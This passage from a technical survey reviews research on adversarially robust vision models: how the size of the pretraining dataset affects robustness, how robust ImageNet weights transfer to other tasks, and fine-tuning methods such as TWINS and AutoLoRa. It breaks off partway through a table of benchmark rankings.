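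Even this comparison changes more than the number of images. ImageNet-21K has about 19 times as many classes as ImageNet-1K, and the network sees each image about 20 times instead of 200. Fewer repeats may be the main benefit. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that training ViT-L for longer on ImageNet-1K brought diminishing gains, whereas tripling the number of samples seen in training on ImageNet-21K added 2.2 points. They conclude that the richness and diversity of the data are essential, but their table has no ImageNet-1K run with 789 million samples. At that length, the larger dataset's advantage would be 3.6 points if the longer schedule added nothing on ImageNet-1K, and still 1.4 points if it added the same 2.2.

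The gains from the web runs are harder to attribute to dataset size alone. Going from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B gives ViT-H about 100 times as many distinct images, but also 6.5 times as many training samples. If every tripling of samples adds 2.2 points, as it did for ViT-L on ImageNet-21K, the longer schedule would account for about 3.7 of ViT-H's 7.7-point gain and 2.3 of the 3.9 points that ViT-L gains on LAION-400M. The new images and captions would together account for the remaining 4.0 and 1.6 points. This estimate is crude because returns to longer training normally shrink, and they shrink faster when images are repeated. A long schedule may also help only because the dataset is large, in which case dividing the gain between the two makes little sense.

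Filtering may also have given DataComp-1B an advantage over LAION-400M, which is relatively uncurated, but Wang and colleagues did not train the same network on each dataset to compare them. They observed no saturation at 5.12 billion samples. However, they trained ViT-H only on the full DataComp-1B dataset and for only one training length, so their results could not have shown a plateau.

### Larger networks and larger datasets

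Increasing model size helped little when the dataset was small. Under PGD-20, ViT-H beat ViT-L by only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K, despite using more than three times the computation, but by 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models need more data to reach their potential. They compare it with earlier findings that the best way to use more computation for language models is to increase model size and training data together.

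The differences in set-up probably don't explain this pattern. An additional attack step in pretraining made almost no difference to ViT-B. The smaller images should have hurt ViT-H on ImageNet-21K, since an 84-pixel image gives it only 36 patches, and ViT-B lost 2.6 points when cut from 49 patches to 36. ViT-H's true advantage on ImageNet-21K may therefore exceed 2.2 points. However, the ImageNet-21K runs in this comparison were also three times as long as the ImageNet-1K runs. A large network may have needed the longer training, the additional images or both.

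The advantage of size was again modest among the largest models. After a final round of training on 6.4 million samples at 336 pixels, ViT-H reached 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the larger ViT-g set the record at 71.0%. Both were pretrained on DataComp-1B with the same schedule. The 1.2-point difference is not much more than sampling error, and both had a clean accuracy of 83.9%.

The benefit of scale also depends on the architecture. With the same two-stage recipe, ConvNeXt-B was ahead of ViT-B on ImageNet-1K, at 54.2% against 52.5%. With the large versions of both networks and LAION-400M, ConvNeXt was behind, at 58.5% against 62.2%. Enlarging both the network and the dataset thus raised ConvNeXt's score by 4.3 points and ViT's by 9.7. Part of this difference could come from the recipe, which Wang and colleagues developed on ViT-B. They could not use it for Swin, another transformer,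 because the shrunken images left too small a grid for its final layers. Data-scaling results from one type of network may therefore not apply to another.

### Robust image-text encoders from scratch

AdvXL keeps only the image network and fine-tunes it on ImageNet. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a complete robust CLIP model, ΔCLIP, which can classify images zero-shot, meaning without any training on the target dataset. A user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose caption best matches the image. Because there is no adversarial fine-tuning on the target dataset, the model's zero-shot robust accuracy depends entirely on its earlier training.

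ΔCLIP uses a ViT-H image encoder and DataComp-1B, with computer-written captions for half of the text. The text encoder first trains on clean data and then stays frozen. Adversarial training of the image encoder has three stages under the l∞ norm:

| Stage | Image size | Attack steps | Radius | Samples seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
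| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The comparison models are versions of OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million unperturbed image-caption pairs, adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K with one of two methods. TeCoA trains the encoder to match perturbed images to their class names. FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to keep its output for a perturbed image close to its output for the clean one. The table gives zero-shot accuracy at ε = 4/255 under two of AutoAttack's four attacks, on 1,000 images from each dataset.

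| Dataset | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 42.5% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
| Caltech101 | 61.0% | 64.0% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.7% | 27.2% | 68.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 8.5% | 12.7% | 88.0% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 2.0% | 2.4% | 30.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

ΔCLIP leads by 17.5 points on ImageNet-1K, where the other two models did their adversarial training, and by 75 points on Stanford Cars. *Double Visual Defense* attributes such gaps to overfitting, since a short adversarial stage on ImageNet makes the encoder robust mainly on images like ImageNet's. Clean accuracy on Stanford Cars supports this explanation. FARE scored 63.8%, down from 77.9% for the CLIP model it started from, while ΔCLIP scored 91.7%. On satellite images, ΔCLIP was no better than the others and its clean accuracy was only 37.8%, so even a billion web images seem to cover some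 subjects poorly.

ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the comparison models (ViT-H against ViT-L), takes larger images, and was trained with richer captions and, for part of training, a larger perturbation radius. No version of it was trained on less data. The results therefore don't show how much robustness a smaller web collection would have given. They do show how well adversarial pretraining on a billion images can work, and that clean pretraining on 400 million image-text pairs did not make up for a small adversarial stage in these models.

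A further experiment suggests that later adversarial training can fail entirely without robust starting weights. LLaVA passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. When Wang, Xie and colleagues trained LLaVA adversarially with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model collapsed. With ΔCLIP, the same kind of training succeeded and raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 59.6% to 64.9% on a set of questions about photographs. Increasing the radius gradually, as Ngnawé and colleagues did, might have prevented the collapse, but nobody reports trying it on LLaVA.

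### Smaller tests of the adversarial data

Two experiments from 2026 vary the number of images used in an adversarial training stage, from 100,000 to about three million. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) adversarially fine-tuned an ordinary CLIP model with a ViT-B encoder on captioned images from LAION-400M. They kept the text encoder frozen and trained with two attack steps at an l∞ radius of only 1/255. Zero-shot robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over 14 datasets, rose steadily with the number of image-caption pairs, from 31.8% with 100,000 pairs to 37.7% with a million. Clean accuracy rose from 53.7% to 55.8%.

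The comparison behind the 5.9-point gain did not hold the number of samples seen constant. The paper's general rule is to stop training when robust accuracy on a small validation task hasn't improved for ten epochs, so a larger dataset can also mean more training. But if the 100,000-pair run stopped under that rule, further passes through the same images were no longer helping, so more training alone would probably not have closed the gap.

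Xing and colleagues also compared different images and text at a similar dataset size. They had another model write a description of every ImageNet image, then ran their method on the images and descriptions. The class-label row comes from an earlier method that trains on ImageNet's labels. All figures are for AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Fine-tuning data | Average of 14 datasets | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
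| ImageNet with class labels | 33.9% | 37.2% |
| ImageNet with written descriptions | 36.9% | 34.3% |
| One million web images with their captions | 37.7% | 29.5% |

Replacing the labels with descriptions and changing the method together added 3 points with no new images. Switching from ImageNet images to web images then added only 0.8 points. The change of method alone is unlikely to explain the 3-point gain, because a similar loss with ImageNet's class names instead of descriptions gave 33.3%. AdvXL also replaces labels with captions when it moves from ImageNet-21K to web data, so some of its gain from that move may come from the text.

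The average difference between pretraining on web images and on ImageNet was small, but the differences on individual datasets were larger. Pretraining on web images gave higher scores on Stanford Cars (24.6% against 19.3%) and on SUN397, a set of scenes (34.4% against 29.0%), while pretraining on ImageNet gave a higher score on pet breeds (65.0% against 59.9%). CLIP weights from ordinary web pretraining showed a similar pattern in Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments.

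These figures are limited evidence about robustness to stronger attacks because the training radius is small. The million-pair model's accuracy falls from 37.7% at 1/255 to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255, the radius used for AdvXL and ΔCLIP.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found no benefit from a larger dataset. An image tokenizer converts a picture into a short sequence of codes from a fixed list, which other models then use in place of the pixels. If an attack changes the codes, every model that relies on them can fail. Their defence fine-tunes the tokenizer's encoder with the objective

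min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ; θ) − hᵢ(x; θ₀)‖² ]

hᵢ is the encoder's output for position i in the sequence, before rounding to the nearest code, and θ₀ denotes the original weights. The attack moves the output as far as it can from the output for the clean image, and training reduces that distance. The objective uses no labels or captions, so training can use any collection of images. They compared ImageNet-1K with CC3M, a set of web images almost three times as large.

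The main text reports slightly better results with CC3M than with ImageNet, but it compares tokenizers of different sizes. Its ImageNet figures match the appendix results for the smaller tokenizer, and its CC3M figures match those for the larger one. The next table uses the appendix results to compare the two datasets for each tokenizer. It shows average robust accuracy over two classification and two image-retrieval tasks, with test radii in the column headings.

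| Tokenizer and training radius | ImageNet, 2/255 | CC3M, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | CC3M, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 8/255 | 49.7% | 48.2% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| Smaller, 16/255 | 47.8% | 45.4% | 36.9% | 34.5% |
| Larger, 8/255 | 55.2% | 54.5% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| Larger, 16/255 | 52.6% | 51.3% | 40.6% | 38.7% |

CC3M is behind in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The classification tasks use only 500 test images each, so the individual gaps are weak evidence that CC3M is worse, and the appendix calls them negligible. But they don't support the claim that the larger dataset improved robustness, even though one epoch of CC3M also involves training on almost three times as many samples.

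Bhagwatkar and colleagues changed the source of the images along with their number, and ImageNet had an advantage because both tokenizers were originally trained on it and one test set is a subset of its classes. The objective may also matter. It trains the encoder only to reproduce its original output, so the encoder can become more stable with new images but can't learn new categories from them. Xing and colleagues drew all their images from one web collection, increased the number tenfold and trained on captions, so additional data could help in more ways.

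## Transfer of robust ImageNet models to other tasks

Few groups can afford adversarial pretraining on web-scale data, so most experiments on transfer reuse smaller, publicly released networks that were adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K. Researchers often say that these robust models "transfer better" than ordinary ones, which can mean either that they reach higher clean accuracy on the new task, usually after fine-tuning on clean images, or that they reach higher accuracy under attack.

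Robust weights raise clean accuracy substantially when the new task has low-resolution images or few training examples, and only slightly otherwise. They also raise accuracy under attack, though in a comparison on three datasets, most of that increase came from higher clean accuracy.

### Clean accuracy on twelve tasks

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide on ImageNet-1K, each with and without an attack. The attack used the l2 norm with nine radii between 0.01 and 5, on colour values scaled from 0 to 1. They then transferred the networks to 12 classification datasets by either linear probing or full fine-tuning, using only clean images. For each dataset they picked the best network and settings of each kind, including the best radius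 for the robust networks, and averaged ten fresh runs. The table gives clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Linear probing, ordinary | Linear probing, robust | Full fine-tuning, ordinary | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
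| Food-101 | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Caltech-101 | 90.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |

The robust networks gained 5.2 points on average with linear probing but only 0.8 with full fine-tuning, which is more accurate on every dataset.

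Outside the two CIFAR datasets, much of the linear-probing gain depends on the widest network. Its ordinary version reached 79.8% on CIFAR-10, and the version trained at radius 0.01 reached 89.9%. In the other three networks, the same radius changed the result by between −1.6 and +2.5 points. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224-pixel image, changes each colour value by less than 0.01 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The two versions of the widest network were also almost equally accurate on ImageNet, so something besides the perturbations may have differed in their training.

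Excluding the widest network reduces the best robust model's average lead over the best ordinary model from 2.7 points to 0.8 on the ten datasets other than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Even this comparison favours the robust models, because the best one was selected from nine perturbation radii. The leads on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hardly change, at 13.9 and 20.5 points.

The same network also affects Salman and colleagues' conclusion that robust networks keep improving with width while ordinary ones level off or get worse. In linear probing on CIFAR-10, networks trained at radius 3 scored 94.8%, 95.1% and 95.5% at one, two and four times the normal width. The ordinary networks scored 79.6%, 81.3% and 79.8%. The robust networks improve slightly but steadily, whereas the decline among ordinary networks depends on the one odd model.

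Salman and colleagues also used the ResNet-50s to build object detectors and segmentation systems, which outline each object in a picture. The best robust ResNet-50 beat the ordinary one on every benchmark, but on one benchmark they compared twelve robust networks with a single ordinary one. On the COCO detection benchmark, a published baseline with a slightly different ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.07 points higher than their best robust result.

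### How a less accurate network can transfer better

Adversarial training at radius 3 lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 62.8%. Earlier work had found that more accurate ImageNet networks transfer better, so this loss should hurt transfer. Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each help transfer when the other is held fixed. They tested the claim about accuracy by training six other convolutional networks at radius 3. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer accuracy with an R² of 0.97 for the robust networks, compared with 0.79 for ordinary versions of the same networks. But the fit was worse for the robust networks on four of the seven datasets tested this way, and six networks is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

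The benefit for those six networks also depended on the task. After full fine-tuning, the robust version of every network did better than the standard version on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by 0.1 to 3.3 points, but worse on Caltech-256, Stanford Cars, Flowers and Pets. A smaller radius might have avoided these drops, since Salman and colleagues found that radii of 1 to 3 suited the CIFAR datasets, while radii about ten times smaller tended to suit the other datasets.

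They suspect that the best radius depends on how much fine detail the task requires. If two classes differ only by δ in the value of a single pixel, a network trained to ignore every perturbation of size ε can't tell them apart when δ is smaller than ε. Some real tasks, such as separating species of bird, may depend on similarly small differences. CIFAR images contain little fine detail, because enlarging them from 32 to 224 pixels a side spreads each original pixel over many new ones.

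To test this explanation, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 pixels and then enlarged them. The table shows clean accuracy for linear probes on ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Original images, ordinary | Original images, radius 3 | Shrunk images, ordinary | Shrunk images, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 89.0% | 87.4% | 56.6% | 78.9% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% |
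| Food-101 | 65.5% | 58.9% | 36.5% | 46.5% |
| Stanford Cars | 44.5% | 40.3% | 13.2% | 24.2% |

The robust network was less accurate on the original photographs in all four datasets, but 10 to 22 points more accurate when the photographs had lost their detail. Its large advantage on CIFAR therefore seems to come mostly from features that still work on blurred, enlarged images.

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) independently reached a similar view in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*. They found that robust networks rely more on shapes and less on textures. On a version of ImageNet with altered textures, a robust ResNet-50 classified 20.1% of images correctly without further training, compared with 11.4% for an ordinary one.

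### When the new task has few images

Utrera and colleagues varied the number of training images on the new task from 100 to the full dataset. They started from ResNet-50s with either ordinary weights or weights from adversarial training at an l2 radius of 3. They kept the early layers fixed and trained the last nine convolutional layers and a new final layer on clean images. The table compares these models with networks trained in full from random weights. For sets of up to 1,600 images, they averaged 20 runs with different random samples.

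| Dataset and starting weights | 100 images | 400 images | 1,600 images | 6,400 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 12.3% | 12.0% | 31.0% | 71.4% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 48.5% | 66.8% | 79.7% | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 51.9% | 71.7% | 83.8% | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 1.3% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 36.7% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 8.0% | 18.6% | 37.9% | 62.3% | 78.5% |
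| CIFAR-100, robust | 8.5% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 66.1% | 79.2% |
| SVHN, random | 19.1% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 23.5% | 37.3% | 62.1% | 82.6% | 95.3% |
| SVHN, robust | 37.9% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% |

Utrera and colleagues compared robust and ordinary ImageNet weights as starting points for six other tasks. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the robust weights did as well with 400 images as the ordinary ones did with 1,600. On CIFAR-10, they needed about half as many images as the ordinary ones to reach 84% accuracy. With the full datasets, their advantage shrank to 0.2 to 0.8 points across the six tasks, and starting from random weights worked better than starting from the robust ones on four of the six. Each of these results comes from one run.

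All six tasks use small images that Utrera and colleagues had to enlarge, and the shrinking experiment suggests that robust features have an advantage on such images. We therefore can't tell from these results how much robust weights would help with a few hundred detailed photographs.

Pretraining gave this benefit even with a weak attack. Weights from one-step adversarial training transferred almost as well as those from 20-step training. Pretraining with random noise of similar size also helped, but less.

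In an earlier experiment, robust pretraining lowered clean accuracy instead of raising it. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, trained linear probes for CIFAR-10 on an ordinary and a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 and got 90.5% from the ordinary network and 88.3% from the robust one. Utrera and colleagues suggest that the type of perturbation explains the difference, since that robust network was trained with the l∞ norm and theirs with l2. Results from Salman and colleagues count against this explanation. In their linear probes on CIFAR-10, a robust network trained with the l∞ norm at 4/255 scored 93.4% and the ordinary network scored 78.2%.

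The two papers' results differ more for ordinary networks than for robust ones. With the same kind of ordinary network and linear probe, Salman and colleagues got accuracy 12 points lower than Shafahi and colleagues did. Salman and colleagues cropped the training images at random scales and let the batch normalisation statistics change during training, and either choice could have hurt the ordinary networks' features. If so, their large linear-probing gains on CIFAR are partly due to a weak baseline, and the gains of 1 to 3 points under full fine-tuning are a better estimate of how much robust pretraining helps.

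These ResNet experiments also don't show whether robust weights would beat the best ordinary weights available. Salman and colleagues mention earlier work in which ordinary pretraining on about 300 million noisily labelled images transferred better than ImageNet pretraining. So a robust network could beat an ordinary one trained on the same million images and still lose to an ordinary one trained on hundreds of millions. ΔCLIP's high clean accuracy on Stanford Cars is encouraging for newer architectures, but it may be mostly due to the size of the network and its dataset.

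### Robust features without adversarial training on the new task

Shafahi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a network could stay robust on a new task without running attacks on that task. They first reset the last few blocks of layers in robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks and retrained them on clean images. The networks stayed robust when only the final blocks were retrained, but robustness dropped suddenly as earlier blocks were retrained too. The earlier layers therefore hold most of the robustness, and a new classifier can use them.

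They next trained linear probes on the features that ImageNet-trained networks extract from clean CIFAR images. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same architecture on CIFAR from random weights. They measured accuracy under attack using PGD-20 at ε = 5/255.

| Target dataset | Ordinary features, clean | Ordinary features, under attack | Robust features, clean | Robust features, under attack | Adversarial training from random weights, under attack |
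|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 88.3% | 22.7% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.8% | 0.1% | 68.9% | 15.2% | 29.5% |

The robust features kept most of the source network's robustness, which was only about 27% on ImageNet. Probes on these features had at most about half the accuracy under attack of adversarially trained networks, but they had considerably higher clean accuracy and took far less computation.

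When Shafahi and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 down to a few images per class, a clean linear probe on robust ImageNet features had higher accuracy, both on clean images and under attack, than adversarial fine-tuning of the same network or adversarial training from random weights. As they added images, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust than the probe, but the probe remained more accurate on clean images. This fits the theory of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust learning needs many examples, because a probe on robust features doesn't have to learn robustness from the new images.

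Shafahi and colleagues also replaced the single final layer with a deeper classifier. On ordinary ImageNet features, a classifier with five hidden layers scored 6.6% on CIFAR-100 under PGD, although nothing in its training should have made it robust. They suspected that vanishing gradients had weakened the attack, and an attack with a different loss reduced accuracy to zero. On robust features, accuracy under this second attack held up as they added layers.

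Fixed features limit clean accuracy, so they also tried updating every layer while keeping the features close to their original values. Write g(x) for the current representation of an image and g₀(x) for the one the robust source network gives. The loss is

cross-entropy( f(x), y ) + λ · ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖₂

This method is a version of learning without forgetting, which trains a network on a new task while preserving its performance on an old one. A large λ holds the features in place, and a small one lets them change to suit the new task. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a linear probe on fixed robust features had 72.1% clean accuracy and 17.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255. With λ = 0.005, clean accuracy rose about 7 points to 79.4%, while accuracy under attack was almost unchanged at 17.6%. Lowering λ to 0.001 raised clean accuracy to 86.2% but reduced accuracy under attack to 4.7%.

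### Robust weights as a start for adversarial fine-tuning

Most users who need robustness will also run attacks during fine-tuning. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured what robust starting weights add in that case. They adversarially fine-tuned all layers of a ResNet-50 with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, starting from random weights, ordinary ImageNet weights, or robust weights released by Salman and colleagues.

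| Dataset and measure | Random | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256, clean | 49.0% | 64.7% | 75.9% |
| Caltech256, under attack | 31.8% | 39.9% | 48.4% |
| CUB, clean | 12.4% | 53.3% | 65.7% |
| CUB, under attack | 3.7% | 19.7% | 26.6% |
| Stanford Dogs, clean | 7.3% | 42.0% | 60.1% |
| Stanford Dogs, under attack | 3.6% | 13.3% | 19.8% |

Starting from robust ImageNet weights instead of ordinary ones raised accuracy under attack by 6 to 9 points and clean accuracy by 11 to 18 points. The share of correct answers that survived the attack changed much less, from 62% to 64% on Caltech256, 37% to 40% on CUB and 32% to 33% on Stanford Dogs. Most of the gain in robust accuracy therefore came from learning the task better. A network that starts from ordinary weights has to learn the new classes and become stable at the same time, and it seems to fall behind on learning the classes.

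Liu and colleagues call robust pretraining indispensable, but they fine-tuned the networks without it at the full perturbation radius from the start. Increasing the radius gradually, as Ngnawé and colleagues do, might have narrowed the gap.

### Keeping robustness during adversarial fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can still erode the benefits of robust pretrained weights, and Robust Linear Initialization is one remedy. Liu and colleagues tested two older ideas before proposing a method of their own. One combined adversarial fine-tuning with the penalty that keeps features close to the source network's, and the other added selected ImageNet images to the fine-tuning data. Neither improved clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robustness. The added images had already been used in pretraining, which may be why they helped much less than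 the new CIFAR-like images that Carmon and colleagues used.

TWINS works through the batch normalisation layers. During ordinary fine-tuning, the averages and spreads in these layers come from the new images and replace the ones saved from robust pretraining. TWINS keeps two copies of the network with shared weights. One copy uses the saved statistics and the other uses those of the current batch. In each training step, the program:

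- creates perturbed images by attacking the copy with current statistics
- sends half of them through each copy
- adds the two losses, with a weight on the one from the saved statistics, and updates the shared weights

Only the copy with current statistics remains in use after training, so classifying an image takes no longer.

The saved statistics also affect the size of training steps. In a normal batch normalisation layer, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. If the weights shrink during training, the steps therefore become larger and noisier. Using saved statistics removes this link between weight size and step size. Liu and colleagues measured larger but relatively steadier gradients with TWINS, and less of the late decline in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues had described. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD fell by 2.9 points between the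 best epoch and the last with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, and by 0.5 points with TWINS.

The effect on final robustness was modest. These are the AutoAttack results at 8/255.

| Dataset | Adversarial fine-tuning | With TWINS | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5% | 49.8% | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.5% | 26.7% | +3.3 |
| Caltech256 | 43.9% | 43.7% | −0.2 |
| CUB | 22.8% | 22.3% | −0.5 |
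| Stanford Dogs | 12.3% | 14.4% | +2.1 |

The average gain was 1.2 points, or 0.7 when both methods used the TRADES loss. Only the gains on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs were clearly larger than sampling error. Clean accuracy rose on all five datasets, by 2.2 points on average.

In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) trace the difficulty to the loss function. Recipes such as TRADES train the same weights both to classify clean images correctly and to give stable predictions under attack. Xu and colleagues computed the gradient of each goal and found that the two gradients pointed in nearly unrelated or even opposing directions. TWINS reduced this conflict somewhat and was also more robust, which they take as a sign that the conflict does harm. This evidence is only suggestive, because TWINS also changes other things about training.

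Their solution gives clean images a path of their own. They add a small correction BA to the pretrained weights, where B and A are thin matrices with less than 5% as many parameters as the network. The loss is

λ₁ · CE( f′(x), y ) + (1 − λ₁) · CE( f(x′), y ) + λ₂ · KL( f(x′), f′(x) )

Here CE is cross-entropy, f is the main network, f′ is the same network with the correction added, and x′ is the perturbed image. The first term, the clean loss, updates the correction but not the main feature layers. Those layers learn only from perturbed images, through the second and third terms. The third term pulls the main network's predictions on the perturbed image towards the corrected network's predictions on the clean image. The correction is no longer needed after training.

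The program also sets the training schedule automatically. It halves the learning rate when accuracy under attack on held-out images stops improving. As clean training accuracy rises, it shifts weight from the first term to the other two, because the corrected network's predictions are then accurate enough to copy. Xu and colleagues started from robust ImageNet-1K ResNets and report higher robust accuracy than TWINS across their tasks, without searching for settings separately for each one.

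### Resistance to ordinary image damage

Robustness can also mean coping with image corruptions such as noise, blur or snow, rather than adversarial attacks. Yamada and Otani (2022) tested only this kind of robustness in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, using 15 types of artificial corruption. Their main measure is the percentage drop in a model's performance from clean to corrupted images.

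Robustness transferred well when the pretrained layers were frozen. On COCO object detection, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 36% of its performance under noise, while one whose ImageNet training had included heavily altered images lost only 16%. After full fine-tuning on clean images, networks trained this way kept part of their advantage in detection and segmentation, but an ordinary Swin Transformer of similar size did better. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least performance of the ResNets. Full fine-tuning can therefore erase this kind of robustness, as Chen and colleagues and Hua and colleagues found for adversarial robustness.

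Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained networks and concluded that adversarial pretraining doesn't help, but their results are mixed. The network trained at the smallest radius, 0.1, lost the least performance on damaged ImageNet images. After fine-tuning for detection and segmentation, it lost the largest share of its performance. But the networks trained at larger radii had lower clean performance to begin with, so a smaller percentage loss doesn't necessarily mean better results. For example, a system that falls from 40 to 20 loses 50%, while one that falls from 30 to 18 loses 40% but scores lower on both clean and damaged images.

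### The size of the source dataset

Nearly all these robust source networks were trained on ImageNet-1K, so the comparisons show the value of adversarial pretraining rather than of more data. Wang and colleagues varied the size of an adversarial pretraining set, but they fine-tuned and tested their classifiers on ImageNet.

Shafahi and colleagues used robust source networks trained on datasets of different sizes, though not in a controlled comparison. Linear probes on CIFAR-10 had 17.7% accuracy under attack when the source network was trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, and 22.7% when it was trained on ImageNet. But the ImageNet figure is for a weaker attack, with a radius of 5/255 instead of 8/255, which could account for the whole difference. Nern and colleagues found that CIFAR-100 was the better source, perhaps because its images have the same resolution as those in CIFAR-10.

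The perturbation radius used in pretraining also affects robustness, even with no new images, so a fair test of dataset size would have to hold it fixed. When Liu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned robust ImageNet networks on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 23.5% to 27.7% depending on the pretraining radius. With the TWINS fine-tuning method, it rose from 26.0% for a radius of 1/255 to 28.6% for 8/255.

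Utrera and colleagues suggest using a large multi-label dataset from Tencent instead of ImageNet for robust pretraining. They are concerned more with the quality of the labels than with the number of images, because many ImageNet pictures show several objects and some of its classes overlap.

For ordinary pretraining, Yamada and Otani compare dataset sizes using Swin-B networks with the same design and image size. When segmenting damaged images, the Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-1K lost a larger share of its performance than the smaller Swin-S, while the one pretrained on ImageNet-22K lost a smaller share than Swin-S. More clean images therefore seem to have helped a large network cope with random damage. Singh and colleagues found no benefit from the same larger dataset under attack, but the two results are compatible because an attacker searches for the most harmful change, and random damage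 is rarely that harmful.

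## Comparisons across many pretrained models

Most experiments so far have compared a few sets of starting weights on one or two architectures, so their results may depend on the choice of network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 backbones (pretrained networks without their final layer) adversarially fine-tuned on six small datasets. The top-ranked backbone was pretrained on ImageNet-22K (also called ImageNet-21K). But among architectures available with both ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-22K weights, pretraining on the larger dataset lowered the score as often as it raised it.

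### How the benchmark ranks networks

The backbones have between 5 and 90 million parameters and include convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids of the two. Twenty-six had standard pretraining with labels and five had adversarial pretraining. The rest learned from captions, from images alone, or from captions followed by labels. Fine-tuning used either cross-entropy on perturbed images (classic adversarial training) or TRADES with β = 1, which makes 80 combinations of backbone and loss. Each combination went through three protocols:

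- full fine-tuning for 50 epochs
- full fine-tuning for 5 epochs
- linear probing for 50 epochs

Every run used a ten-step attack during training, with an l∞ radius of 4/255. The target datasets cover aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and satellite views of land use, and each has between 1,020 and 6,922 training images.

Each fine-tuned network then went through five tests: clean images, images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise, and attacks under the l∞, l2 and l1 norms. The appendix describes changing the perturbation from one image to the next, so each image seems to get only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. If so, the accuracies under attack are higher than standard AutoAttack would give.

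The benchmark ranks the 80 combinations on five tests for each of six datasets, giving 30 rankings. The Borda score, a method borrowed from elections, gives a combination one point for every place it finishes above the bottom in each ranking. First place is worth 79 points if there are no ties, so the highest possible total is 2,370. The benchmark also adds up each combination's 30 accuracies. Dividing that sum by 30 gives the mean accuracy, which is easier to interpret and appears in the tables below.

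Only six of the 30 rankings concern l∞ attacks, the main subject of the earlier experiments. The five tests tend to rank the networks similarly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8, but a high score can still come partly from good accuracy on clean or damaged images.

### Long and short fine-tuning

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, all of the ten highest-ranked combinations used TRADES.

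| Place | Network | Pretraining | Borda score | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt-B | labels, ImageNet-22K | 2,281 | 66.0% |
| 2 | CoAtNet-2 | labels, ImageNet-12K then 1K | 2,127 | 62.5% |
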